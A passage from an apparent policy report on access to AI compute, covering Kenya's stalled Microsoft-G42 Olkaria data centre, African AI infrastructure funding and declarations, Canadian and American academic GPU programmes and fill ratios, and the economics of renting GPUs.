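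A shortage of electricity probably explains why Kenya could not have the full site by 2026, but the payment dispute better explains why nobody started the first phase. Ruto had a reason to prefer the electricity explanation, because he was using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme and faces an election in 2027. Khusoko also mentions that American officials' concerns about G42's ties to China had delayed security clearance for the most advanced chips, a problem that more power stations would not have solved.

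### Stalled but not cancelled

The Kenyan government denies that the project has failed. In early May 2026 Thigo called reports of a suspension "incorrect" and said that Ruto had only meant to show how much power such projects need, according to the state broadcaster KBC in *Kenya clarifies status of $1 billion microsoft-G42 data centre project*. Lusige (2026) reported the same denial on 9 May in *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*. After the Bloomberg story, Tanui told reporters that talks were continuing and that the project "is not failed or withdrawn", TechCentral reported.

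These statements can all be true of a project that nobody is building. Olkaria was announced but stopped at the next step, finance. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) still described it as suspended. In September, Microsoft appointed Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, to lead its East African business. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called Olkaria the company's "most stalled African project". The appointment suggests that Microsoft still has something to negotiate.

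A month later Microsoft reportedly told staff at its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi that it was closing the centre's engineering operations (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*). The centre had 500 employees in 2024, and its developers were supposed to mentor start-ups as part of the same $1 billion package. The closure weakens the hope that the rest of the package would survive without the data centre, though it doesn't settle the data centre's own future.

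Some researchers continued to treat the project as if it were under way. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (July 2026) lists the data centre as "under development" and uses Kenya to argue that countries can cut the emissions of sovereign AI by choosing sites with renewable power. The argument may be right, but the Olkaria project is not yet evidence for it.

Other companies did build in Kenya during these two years. allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026) reports that Digital Realty, which operates data centres in many countries, launched its NBO2 facility in Nairobi in September 2026. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reports that Oracle is preparing a cloud region at the premises of iXAfrica, a local operator, and was close to launching it in mid-November. Tanui says that Oracle and the other operators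 asked the government only for power, connections and security. Airtel began building a $150 million data centre outside Nairobi in 2025, but Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City* reports that its opening has been delayed from early 2027 to July.

### Forty-six announced projects

Kenya might be unusual, so a wider sample helps. In *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Hung, Adan and colleagues (2026) examined 46 publicly announced projects across Africa between 2019 and 2025. The projects were worth $12.7 billion in total, an average of about $276 million each. To work out who was investing in what and where, they used a value-chain framework, which divides an industry into the successive layers that go into its product.

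Global data-centre operators, large technology companies and development finance institutions (public lenders that invest in poorer countries) dominate the sample. The investors therefore include public bodies, whose boards answer to governments, as well as companies that answer only to shareholders. Most of the money went to South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt.

Capital and physical infrastructure took 73% of the funding, or about $9.3 billion. This figure doesn't measure foreign ownership of African compute or how many projects are complete. Hung and colleagues contrast this spending with control, which they find concentrated in the compute layer among a few global technology companies. They call this "asymmetrical interdependence". The companies need the buildings, land and power that most of the money pays for, but hosting these gives countries little say over the computing.

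The sample consists of announcements, so like any such list it can count projects that have no chips. A project like Olkaria would make up 8% of the $12.7 billion even with none installed. Because the study starts from projects, it leaves out countries that held policy seats but attracted no projects.

Even so, Rwanda hosted the summit that produced Africa's main declaration on AI, and the African Union has made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI and digital health, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty*. Neither country is among the four where investment clusters. Those four are large markets that already had data centres. Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, count 64 data centres in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria, 19 in Kenya and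 13 in Egypt, which also has many undersea cables. Customers and cables are enough to explain this pattern. But Rwanda's summit took place in April 2025, less than a year before the sample ends, so it is too early to say that hosting brought Rwanda nothing.

### Declarations and the money behind them

At the Rwandan summit, 49 countries endorsed the Kigali Declaration, which called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. That is almost five times the value of all the projects that Hung and colleagues found in seven years. Split equally, it would cost each signatory more than $1.2 billion, so the fund would depend heavily on outside investors. Public records of money paid into it are hard to find. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* describes the fund as established, which may be formally correct, but it also puts Africa's total at about 15,000 GPUs.

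South Africa's G20 presidency produced a smaller and slightly more definite promise. At the leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI infrastructure across Africa, as Oladimeji (2025) reported in *UAE to Invest $1bn in AI Infrastructure across Africa*. The UAE named the Abu Dhabi Exports Office as the agency that would spend the money, but gave no timetable or projects. The pledge is one of the better candidates for a case of policy influence bringing access to compute, because a summit in Africa gave the UAE an occasion to make it. It would count only if the money bought compute that the UAE would not have paid for anyway, which is uncertain because the UAE was already active in Kenya.

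Global declarations have produced even fewer measurable results. The SAIIA author complained that such efforts had not added a megawatt. That was true of the New Delhi Declaration, from India's AI summit in February 2026, and of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, though the organisation was founded only in July and had had little time to add any.

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity in July 2024, and in August 2025 it agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Neither decision provided money for chips. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) still recommended a multilateral financing window for capacity building.

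A UN agency has provided some computing, however. The UN Development Programme's timbuktoo initiative has launched what it calls AI Compute Nodes in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa. They run on small renewable grids, so they cannot hold many chips, but they are at least in the countries meant to use them.

Lenders have also moved faster than the conferences. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, committed $100 million to the African data-centre company Raxio, according to *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026). Governments own the corporation and vote on its board, so their votes there directly affect funding, unlike votes on a declaration. A country that wants data centres might gain more from a competent director at a development bank than from a seat on an AI panel.

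Comparing several commitments by the furthest stage they had reached in late 2026 shows how little the headline amounts reveal:

| Commitment | Announced size | Origin | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Kigali Declaration | Pledged |
| Emirati investment in Africa | $1 billion | G20 summit | Pledged, agency named |
| Olkaria | $1 billion, 100 MW at first | Company deal, promoted on a state visit | Letter of intent |
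| Off-grid data centre in Mombasa | $1.5 billion | Company proposal | Proposed |
| Airtel's data centre outside Nairobi | $150 million, 44 MW | Company plan | Under construction |
| Oracle's Nairobi region | Inside an existing operator's site | Company plan | Close to launch |
| NBO2, Nairobi | One facility | Company plan | Open |

Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, proposed the Mombasa data centre and intends to run it without Kenya's grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). The table includes the proposal because company plans can also be speculative.

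The projects not tied to a summit are further along, but they are also much smaller, which makes them easier to finance and power. A fair test would compare diplomatic and commercial projects of the same size. The table also omits commercial plans that companies dropped before anyone wrote about them, while failed projects backed by a president get reported. NBO2 is open, but it rents space to cloud providers, banks and other businesses, and much of what they install there may be ordinary servers rather than AI hardware.

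Elsewhere on the continent, Nigeria opened an AI data centre in Lagos, and a national AI hub there added shared computing for projects past the pilot stage, according to *AI infrastructure becomes Africa's next strategic investment battleground* by the South African law firm Adams & Adams. African capacity will grow in any case, and Techeconomy cites a forecast that it will triple to about 1.2 GW by 2030, which implies about 0.4 GW now. The full Olkaria site would have had two and a half times the continent's current capacity.

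### Countries with chips and countries with seats

South Africa had data centres long before it chaired the G20 in 2025. Microsoft opened its first African cloud region there in 2019, and Amazon and Google followed. In April 2026, while the Kenyan talks were failing, Microsoft announced $329 million for South African land, power, water and extra capacity in its existing regions. This is probably the programme Adams mentions. Microsoft already had customers and working data centres in South Africa, whereas in Kenya it would have had to start from nothing and find customers afterwards.

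India comes closest to having both a seat in AI governance and the chips. It hosted the 2026 summit, and its government subsidises GPU time for researchers and start-ups on privately owned machines. By the end of 2025 the programme offered more than 38,000 GPUs. But Indian taxpayers fund it, and the cabinet approved it in March 2024, almost a year before India became the next summit host, so the summit cannot have caused the original decision. Hosting may still have helped indirectly, since Prime Minister Narendra Modi had promised an AI programme at an earlier AI meeting in New Delhi in December 2023, and it would have been awkward to break a promise made in front of foreign guests. The outcome depended on a budget and a large home market, which most summit hosts lack.

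The Gulf states obtained chips in a different way. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If a GB300 counts for at least as much as the older GB200, each permit covers nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents or more. That is several times Africa's 15,000 GPUs, though permission to buy chips does not mean they have been installed. Saudi Arabia could bargain with much the same assets as the Emirates.

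G42 was also a partner in the Kenyan project. The Next Web notes that over about eighteen months the company announced large capacity in the United States, Italy and France. G42 had the same backers in Abu Dhabi for all these projects, but it went ahead with plans in the richer countries while its Kenyan plan waited for a guaranteed buyer. The countries differ in many ways, but one obvious difference is local customers' ability to pay.

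Malaysia has attracted many data centres without presiding over an AI summit and with only a modest part in writing AI rules. By 2025 the state of Johor had several hundred megawatts in operation, in the same range as all of Africa. Neighbouring Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019. Johor had cheaper land and available power, so developers who wanted to serve Singapore built there.

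These figures can't be used to rank the countries because they measure different things. India's figure counts chips that companies have offered to the programme, the Gulf figures are limits on purchases, and Johor's megawatts include ordinary servers. But they are enough to show that a country can attract data centres without much standing in AI governance, as Malaysia did, and can fail to get one despite having seats and its president's personal backing, as Kenya did.

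Neither case rules out a smaller effect. If a seat raised the chance of getting a data centre from 20% to 30%, a few cases would not be enough to show it. These countries were also chosen because they are well known, which makes them a poor sample. Testing for a modest effect would require data from many countries, both before and after each gained its seat.

Such a test would also have to account for reverse causation. Cai and Guan treat a country's capabilities, including its compute, as the main explanation for the choices it can make in AI governance. They group India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries able to pursue technological and regulatory independence. If forums invite countries because they have money, markets and compute, seats will correlate with data centres even if no seat has ever brought one. India's record fits this reading fairly well.

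### The paradox of participation

In a 2022 paper, *At the Tensions of South and North*, the AI governance researcher Marie-Therese Png described a "paradox of participation", in which countries of the Global South can gain a place in AI governance while the structures that disadvantage them persist. Applied to compute, the argument is roughly that a forum makes its decisions more legitimate by including poorer countries, which then sign a declaration in favour of wider access. The distribution of compute doesn't change, because the owners of the chips, who may have signed the declaration too, remain free to sell to whoever pays most.

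The declarations of 2025 and 2026 fit this description. Cai and Guan conclude that the basis of inclusive governance is "not seats at the table but capability provision", by which they mean the ability to evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and use compute. They published this for a conference in Shanghai, where the new cooperation organisation is also based. China has an interest in presenting itself as a provider of these capabilities, but the conclusion doesn't depend on who provides them.

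Poorer countries still have reason to take part in AI governance despite the paradox. Cai and Guan credit them with "limited but meaningful agency". A group of countries can combine separate demands into one agenda through the African Union or BRICS, move discussion from the dangers of AI towards its uses in development, and adapt international principles to local law or propose principles of its own. These gains might lead to compute later. A ministry that has learned in a UN working group what a cloud contract should contain may notice a bad payment guarantee before signing. A government could also demand the clauses against lock-in that Cai and Guan want, which would let the country change suppliers.

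The timing also supports this reply. Large data centres take years to finance and build, while the UN panel dates from 2025 and the Shanghai organisation is only months old, so it is too early to expect either to have brought one. Countries with strong research institutions, such as Canada, may also have other ways to use their reputation to get computing time.

But a benefit that is always slow and indirect is hard to distinguish from no benefit. The reply would be more convincing if its supporters named an early sign of the benefit and a date by which it should appear. The sign could be the first payment from the Africa AI Fund, or a contract that gives local universities a fixed amount of GPU time. Kenya may provide a small test. Bloomberg's sources thought that Microsoft and G42 might scale the project back, and The Next Web discusses a smaller version funded mainly by G42. A first phase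 of 100 MW or less would fit Kenya's grid much better than the full site. If Kenya's negotiators obtained one without a large payment guarantee, and with part of its capacity reserved for Kenyan researchers on predictable terms, that would show that experience in AI diplomacy can help in a negotiation over chips.

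## Whether research standing brings GPU time

Canada's experience suggests that research standing does not attract compute by itself. The country has one of the strongest reputations in AI research. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who developed several of the ideas behind modern AI, did much of that work at Canadian universities, and in 2017 Canada became one of the first countries to adopt a national AI strategy. But until recently it had very little public hardware for its researchers. In March 2024 The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, found that Canada had the least publicly available computing infrastructure in the G7, with half the performance of the next lowest, the United Kingdom.

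### Money for people before machines

The 2017 strategy provided C$125 million over five years, mainly to attract and keep researchers, and at first this seemed to work. The *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), by ISED, the federal department responsible for innovation and science, cites a ranking that put Canada second in the world in 2019, with 10% of the most elite AI researchers. A second phase began in 2021 with C$443.8 million over ten years, of which C$208 million went to research chairs and related programmes and only C$40 million to compute.

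The C$40 million was for three clusters, in Quebec City, Toronto and Edmonton, meant mainly for AI researchers. They were due by mid-2023, but most of the work ran one to two years late. ISED attributes the delay mostly to procurement, which involved many organisations at a time when equipment was scarce, and partly to slow negotiations over how to divide the GPU time. By 2022, before any of the clusters was due, Canada's share of elite researchers had fallen to 3% and its rank to sixth. ISED says this was because other countries' research communities grew faster. The ranking can't show whether more GPUs would have helped, but people interviewed for the evaluation said that compute at the AI institutes attracts talent.

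The government promised much more in its 2024 budget. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides C$2 billion into up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public machines and up to C$300 million to help companies buy compute. The government later raised the last amount to C$1 billion. By late November 2026 the main programmes had got this far:

| Programme | Federal money | Progress |
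|---|---|---|
| Three AI research clusters | C$40 million | Running |
| Extra GPUs at the University of Toronto | C$42.5 million | Installation due in the first half of 2026 |
| Compute for the AI company Cohere | Up to C$240 million | Committed |
| AI Compute Access Fund, for companies | C$1 billion | C$118 million committed to 89 companies |
| Public supercomputer | Up to C$890 million | No builder chosen |

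The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reports that the government's first commitment under the compute strategy was to a company, Cohere, which will use the money to buy compute at a data centre that the American firm CoreWeave is building in Ontario. The University of Toronto's grant came second and was less than a fifth as large. According to BetaKit's *Feds commit $42.5 million to expand AI compute infrastructure*, the university expected the grant to triple the GPU capacity of Trillium, a supercomputer that opened in August 2025 with 252 GPUs.

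The public supercomputer is still some way off. The government took applications from April to 1 June 2026. At the end of October it had not picked a winner, but the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised an announcement "early in the new year" (McLauchlan 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). In its *Program guide*, ISED asks applicants to aim for significant service within 18 months of signing an agreement. If all goes well, researchers might start using the machine in the second half of 2028, eleven years after the first AI strategy. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, sets a more cautious target of 2031.

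Canada's reputation probably helped win this money. When the call for applications opened, Solomon argued that Canada was already at the forefront of AI and that "what we need now is access to large-scale computing power", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). A minister from a country without famous researchers couldn't have made quite the same case, but such countries have found other arguments. India, which has no comparable record of AI prizes, subsidises time on tens of thousands of GPUs for researchers and start-ups. A country's research standing may help in a budget debate, but it doesn't seem necessary, and in Canada it took a long time to have any effect.

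### How a researcher applies for GPUs

Standing could matter more to an individual scientist than to a country. Most academic GPU time in Canada comes from shared clusters, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a federally funded non-profit, runs an annual competition for it. Applicants must hold a faculty post at a Canadian academic institution and request at least 25 "RGU-years". A reference GPU unit, or RGU, expresses the performance of different GPUs on one scale. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, counts 1,738 RGUs on one cluster as 143 H100-class GPUs, so an H100 is worth about 12 RGUs, and the minimum request is about two H100s running for a year.

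More than 100 volunteer experts from Canadian universities then judge the applications in ten committees covering fields such as astronomy, neuroscience and computer science. They consider the project's scientific quality and feasibility, whether the request suits its aims, and whether the applicant will use the machines efficiently. Each application gets a single score out of 5, and the average in 2025 was 3.9. Meanwhile, the Alliance's technical staff check whether the software will run, the chosen cluster is suitable and the amount requested is reasonable.

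Almost no applicants get everything they ask for. The Alliance scales GPU requests down according to the score, the technical justification, the applicant's earlier GPU use, the field of research and the size of the group. For ordinary processors, it also gives no allocation to projects that score below 2.1. Unsuccessful applicants can still run programs when the machines have room, but they wait longer in the queue and have no guaranteed amount of computing time.

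These rules are supposed to reward a good project more than a famous name. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada states that it judges the computing project "rather than the merits of the overall research program". Reputation may still influence reviewers, who are unlikely to forget what they know about an applicant. The criteria also favour established groups, because past access makes future access easier. A large laboratory that used many GPUs last year can document its needs more convincingly than a new professor who had none.

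Research standing counts more openly on the three AI clusters, which were meant to give priority to AI researchers and holders of the national AI chairs. Researchers fall into three tiers, depending on where they work and who supervises them. By default, the top two tiers receive 85% of each cluster and the third receives 10%. Between April 2026 and spring 2027, Mila's researchers have 3,382 RGUs across the three clusters, about a quarter of what all the winners of the national competition received in 2025. This is the clearest case in Canada of research standing bringing GPU time that researchers would not otherwise have had. Mila has this privileged share because the government chose to build its AI strategy around it and two other institutes with strong researchers.

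### What the fill ratio measures

A simple way to measure how far a programme meets demand is its fill ratio, the GPU time granted divided by the GPU time requested. In 2025 Canadian researchers requested 43,862 RGU-years and received 13,673, which gives a ratio of 31%:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, for all resources | 670 | 702 |
| GPU capacity (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| GPU time requested (RGU-years) | 23,990 | 43,862 |
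| GPU time granted (RGU-years) | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Fill ratio | 21% | 31% |

GPU capacity more than tripled in a year, but the fill ratio rose by only ten percentage points because requests nearly doubled. In the same competition, capacity in ordinary processors also tripled in 2025, but requests for them grew by only about 10%, so their fill ratio rose from 43% to 84%. Some of the extra demand for GPUs must come from the growth of AI research, and some from scientists who had previously thought it pointless to ask for much. The number of applications rose by only 5%, so the increase came mainly from larger requests.

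The 2026 round offered applicants the same five GPU clusters as the year before, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC available resources*. Any large improvement that year would have needed new chips within those clusters, such as the ones planned for Trillium, or smaller requests.

A fill ratio can also change when neither the machines nor the researchers' needs have changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten laboratories each need 10 GPUs and a programme has 50:

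- If all ten request what they need, the ratio is 50 ÷ 100, or 50%.
- If all ten expect a cut and request double, it is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%.
- If five laboratories think they have no chance and don't apply, it is 50 ÷ 50, or 100%.

The third case is the worst for science, because half of the laboratories get nothing, but it produces a perfect score.

Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate. If nine of the ten laboratories request 20 GPUs each and the tenth honestly requests 10, the total is 190, and an equal percentage cut leaves everyone with 26% of their request, or about 5.3 GPUs for each of the nine and 2.6 for the tenth. Technical reviews and records of past use should limit exaggeration, but they don't seem to have eliminated it. The Alliance reports that most GPU applicants ask for more than they need and then leave part of it unused, though it blames the difficulty of estimating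 GPU needs and doesn't accuse anyone of exaggerating deliberately.

The number of researchers who never apply is harder to estimate. The Alliance's machines serve more than 5,800 faculty members, and at most 12% of them applied in 2025, even if every application came from a different person. Many of the others probably need no GPUs or can manage with spare capacity. In 2024 the Alliance raised the minimum request to reduce the number of applications, which removed some small users from the figures without meeting their needs any better.

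The Alliance granted only 70% of its GPU time in 2025, although it turned down more than two-thirds of the time requested. On Trillium, it granted 1,277 of 2,928 RGU-years, while applicants wanted 3,766. One reason it left time unallocated is that a project may need a particular type of GPU. Researchers without an award can use the remaining time when GPUs are idle, and many groups reach or exceed the minimum award this way. Canadian researchers therefore get more GPU time than the 31% suggests, though they can't plan a long project around the extra time.

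### The American pilot becomes permanent

The United States took a different approach with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The NSF connected researchers to existing university supercomputers and to services that companies had donated, rather than building one large machine. By about the start of 2026, the pilot had supported more than 500 research projects and 5,000 students, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*.

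Applying to the NAIRR Pilot takes much less work than applying in Canada. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), researchers can send a proposal of up to three pages at any time. At least two reviewers read it in roughly monthly rounds, and a committee then matches successful projects with suitable machines, sometimes giving them less than they requested. Applicants hear back within three months and have a year to use what they receive. Reviewers consider whether the team can start immediately and has worked at a similar scale, but applicants don't need "a lengthy list of accolades and achievements". For applicants without previous results, the pilot added small start-up awards, which last up to three months and take two weeks to review.

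In January 2026, five of the pilot's federally funded systems had a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs. If 250 projects had shared them all for a year, each would have averaged about five GPUs. The real average was probably lower because some of these systems also serve other NSF programmes, although many projects used older GPUs or company services instead. Teaching awards can be much smaller. Dahan and colleagues give applicants the example of a class of 150 students that would need 3,000 GPU-hours for its final projects, or one GPU running for about four months.

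Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. The NSF is now making it permanent. In September it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) $35 million over five years to run a national operations centre with a partner in Texas. The centre will coordinate the providers, operate the application portal and support users. This makes the programme more secure but does little to enlarge it. At the Amazon price quoted by the World Bank, $7 million a year would rent about eight machines with H100s, and the centre needs the money for staff and services. Most of the chips will still have to come from other budgets or from companies.

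### British and European machines

Britain put more money into a single site. The government paid £225 million, according to The Logic, for Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, part of the AI Research Resource, the national programme for academic AI computing. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each containing an H100-class GPU. That is more than three times the capacity of the five clusters in Canada's 2025 competition. Part of the difference is that Britain bought one large machine while Canada spread its spending over several universities.

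The European programme, EuroHPC, is larger still, with 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and companies computing time and technical help. The German supercomputer JUPITER alone has about 24,000 GH200s. Canada joined EuroHPC on 30 October 2026, so Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on JUPITER.

If Canadian scientists get time on JUPITER, it will be partly because of diplomacy. Canada joined as part of a broad agreement with the EU that also covers energy exports, defence contracts and student exchanges. Research standing may have made Canada a more attractive member, and a good scientific record should help individual applicants. But other countries with excellent scientists don't have such an agreement, so their researchers can't apply.

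### A thousandth of OpenAI's fleet

All these programmes provide a tiny fraction of the compute that a frontier developer has. The table converts the Canadian figures at 12.15 RGUs per H100, the rate implied by Mila's figures. The conversion is rough because RGUs and H100-equivalents measure performance differently, but it is close for the Canadian cluster Fir. Fir's 7,808 RGUs convert to 643 H100s, and Lockwood, who keeps notes on the world's supercomputers, lists Fir as having 640.

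| Pool of compute | Approximate H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time granted in Canada's 2025 competition | 1,100 | 0.06% |
| H100-class GPUs on five systems in the NAIRR pilot | 1,360 | 0.08% |
| All five Canadian clusters in the competition | 1,600 | 0.09% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 100% |

Even if the Alliance had granted every request in full, Canadian researchers would have had about 3,600 H100s, or 0.2% of OpenAI's compute. All the GPU time the Alliance granted in 2025 cost about C$16 million at its own rate of C$1,167 per RGU-year, while OpenAI's reported cloud bill that year was $16.3 billion.

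The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI uses much of its compute to answer customers' questions, which universities don't have to do. A fairer measure may be what the academic machines could train. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach the American reporting threshold of 2023 in about 145 days. Canada's 1,600 would need 12.5 times as long, or about five years, with all the academic clusters in the competition working on nothing else. The clusters don't have enough GPU time for a Canadian professor to repeat a frontier training run, however highly a review committee scores the application.

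### GPUs from companies

A well-known researcher can get around this limit by working with a company that owns or rents far more chips. The three main ways are to accept donated services, hold a joint post, or leave the university altogether. Options that require the researcher to give up more independence generally offer more compute.

Donated services are an important part of the NAIRR pilot. In January 2026 its partners included cloud providers such as Microsoft, and Anthropic and OpenAI offered access to their models. Researchers have to publish their results openly, and scientific reviewers judge ordinary proposals before a matching committee assigns machines, so a donor can't simply choose who gets its resources. But every provider has a representative on that committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the private partners, evidently because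 the pilot's organisers realised that some scientists would object.

Companies have more say in the pilot's "deep partnerships", which are closer collaborations on selected projects, each with its own possible topics, expectations and deadlines. A researcher whose interests match the company's may get expert help as well as chips, but someone who wants to study the company's mistakes may not find a suitable partnership. Donors can also withdraw. Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause", which left Microsoft as the only one of the three big cloud providers still taking part.

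The kind of support a company gives also affects which questions a researcher can study. Credits for a cloud service let a laboratory train and alter its own model. Credits for a commercial model usually let the laboratory send questions and study the answers, but not inspect the weights or repeat the training. This is enough to test whether a chatbot gives poor medical advice, for example, but not to find out which part of its training caused the problem.

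In a joint post, a professor works for a university and a company at once. Sanja Fidler, for example, has positions at the University of Toronto and Nvidia. Raquel Urtasun also teaches at Toronto and runs the self-driving truck company Waabi. For the university, this may be much better than losing the professor, since students still get supervision and some of the contacts. But the professor normally gets access to the company's chips through the company job. The company decides which projects get them, what the professor may publish and whether university students can use the chips. A professor who leaves the company can't expect to keep access.

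Full-time recruitment is the most direct way to turn a scientific reputation into compute, but only the person who moves gains access. When researchers leave, Canada also loses some of the standing that was supposed to attract compute. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students, co-founded OpenAI, which now uses about a thousand times as much compute as all the Canadian clusters in the 2025 competition. According to ISED, rival countries offer the same researchers advanced compute, higher pay and faster immigration. Of the Canadian AI chairs who answered a survey for ISED's evaluation, 61% had considered a position abroad. The survey didn't isolate the effect of GPUs, so it can't show how many would have stayed for a larger cluster.

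Canada's subsidies also favour people who move into business. The AI Compute Access Fund pays up to half of a company's cloud bill, or 80% if the provider is Canadian. To qualify, a company needs fewer than 500 employees, a plan for selling its product, and either revenue or a substantial round of investment, and publications don't count (Riehl, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*). The 89 companies chosen so far will receive an average of C$1.3 million each. Their combined C$118 million is more than seven times the cost of all the GPU time granted to academics in 2025, but the academic awards cover only one year and the company awards may last longer, so the real gap is probably smaller. In November the government also pledged 500 MW of Canadian-controlled AI compute, which could run about 350,000 H100s. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign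 AI compute pledge* (2026) presents it mainly as help for start-ups that larger companies are crowding out of the market.

### Good research on a few chips

One objection is that none of this matters much, because good research often needs little compute. The Alliance's guiding principles state that there is "no direct correlation" between the resources a project needs and the quality of its results. It would be a mistake to judge a theorist, or a biologist with a small but excellent dataset, by the number of GPUs they use. In AI safety, too, researchers taught people something important about open models by stripping the safety training from Llama 2 Chat on a single GPU.

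Canada's publication record supports this argument. According to the evaluation, Canada ranked second in the world for AI papers per person in 2024, despite having had the least public compute in the G7. Its three national AI institutes produced between 1,164 and 1,402 peer-reviewed publications a year, at least twice their target. Evidently, a research community could be productive without more GPUs. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could use about four GPUs at a time, which was enough to do plenty of publishable work.

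A count of papers leaves out the projects that researchers gave up or never considered. People choose questions they can answer with the equipment they have, so a shortage of GPUs may change the subjects of papers without reducing their number. Someone with four GPUs can study a small model thoroughly, find faults in a model that a company has released, or invent a better training method, but can't check whether that method still works in a model trained with thousands of times more compute. Some abilities and failures may appear only at that scale. A shortage therefore does most harm to independent research on the largest models, whose developers have the most reason to prefer their own conclusions.

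Public programmes could relieve part of this shortage without matching OpenAI's fleet. If the Alliance reserved 5% of its 1,600 H100s for one ambitious project, the team would have 80 chips for a year, twenty times what the typical academic had. The team could experiment on medium-sized models, which could show whether a result changes as models grow, but it couldn't train a frontier model. The same chips could instead support roughly 40 smaller projects from other applicants at the minimum award of about two H100s each, so reviewers would have to decide whether one large experiment was worth more than all of them.

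## Whether rented or shared compute can be relied on

A government or university without enough chips of its own can rent them by the hour, and this usually works. OpenAI and Anthropic grew into two of the world's largest users of AI compute mainly on rented hardware. It is less certain whether a smaller customer can rely on renting, and the answer depends partly on how much harm an interruption would do.

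### What renting saves

Renting spares the customer from buying equipment that soon loses its value. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of an AI data centre's capital cost, according to Bank of America figures quoted in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Owners replace this equipment every three to six years. A customer who rents can move to newer chips as soon as the provider installs them.

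Whether renting is cheaper than buying depends on how much the chip will be used. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual deals with specialist GPU cloud companies put the rental price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At that rate, renting a chip around the clock for a year costs about $24,000, close to the $25,000 that Epoch AI assumed for buying one. A laboratory that will keep a chip busy for four years would probably save money by buying it, even after paying for the server, electricity and staff. But a month's rent is only about $2,000, so a laboratory that needs the chip for one month a year has little reason to buy.

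Tenants also leave the risk of weak demand with the owner. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model of a 100 MW data centre, 5% more revenue raises the site's lifetime value by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue has a proportional effect, a 10% drop in rents would cut that value by about 17%. The owner would bear the loss, while new tenants would pay less.

### Cheaper models and dearer chips

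Many customers only want a model's answers, whichever chips produce them, and they have a growing choice of suppliers. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% over the same 27 months, roughly halving each year. The brief also reports that eight developers now have a model among those with the best performance for their price, compared with two developers three years ago, and that a model usually stays in that group for only a few months.

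A ministry that dislikes its supplier's terms can therefore expect a comparable model from a competitor fairly soon, but its bill may still grow. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than a simple chatbot does. If the price per token falls to a fifth but an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The choice of suppliers is also narrower than it looks, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and eight competing companies may be subject to only two governments.

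GPU rents have moved in the other direction, rising for much of 2026. Token prices can fall while rents rise because newer chips and better software produce more tokens per hour. A customer who buys tokens can benefit from these improvements without doing anything, but a laboratory that rents chips to train its own model has to pay the higher rent.

### An open model still needs somewhere to run

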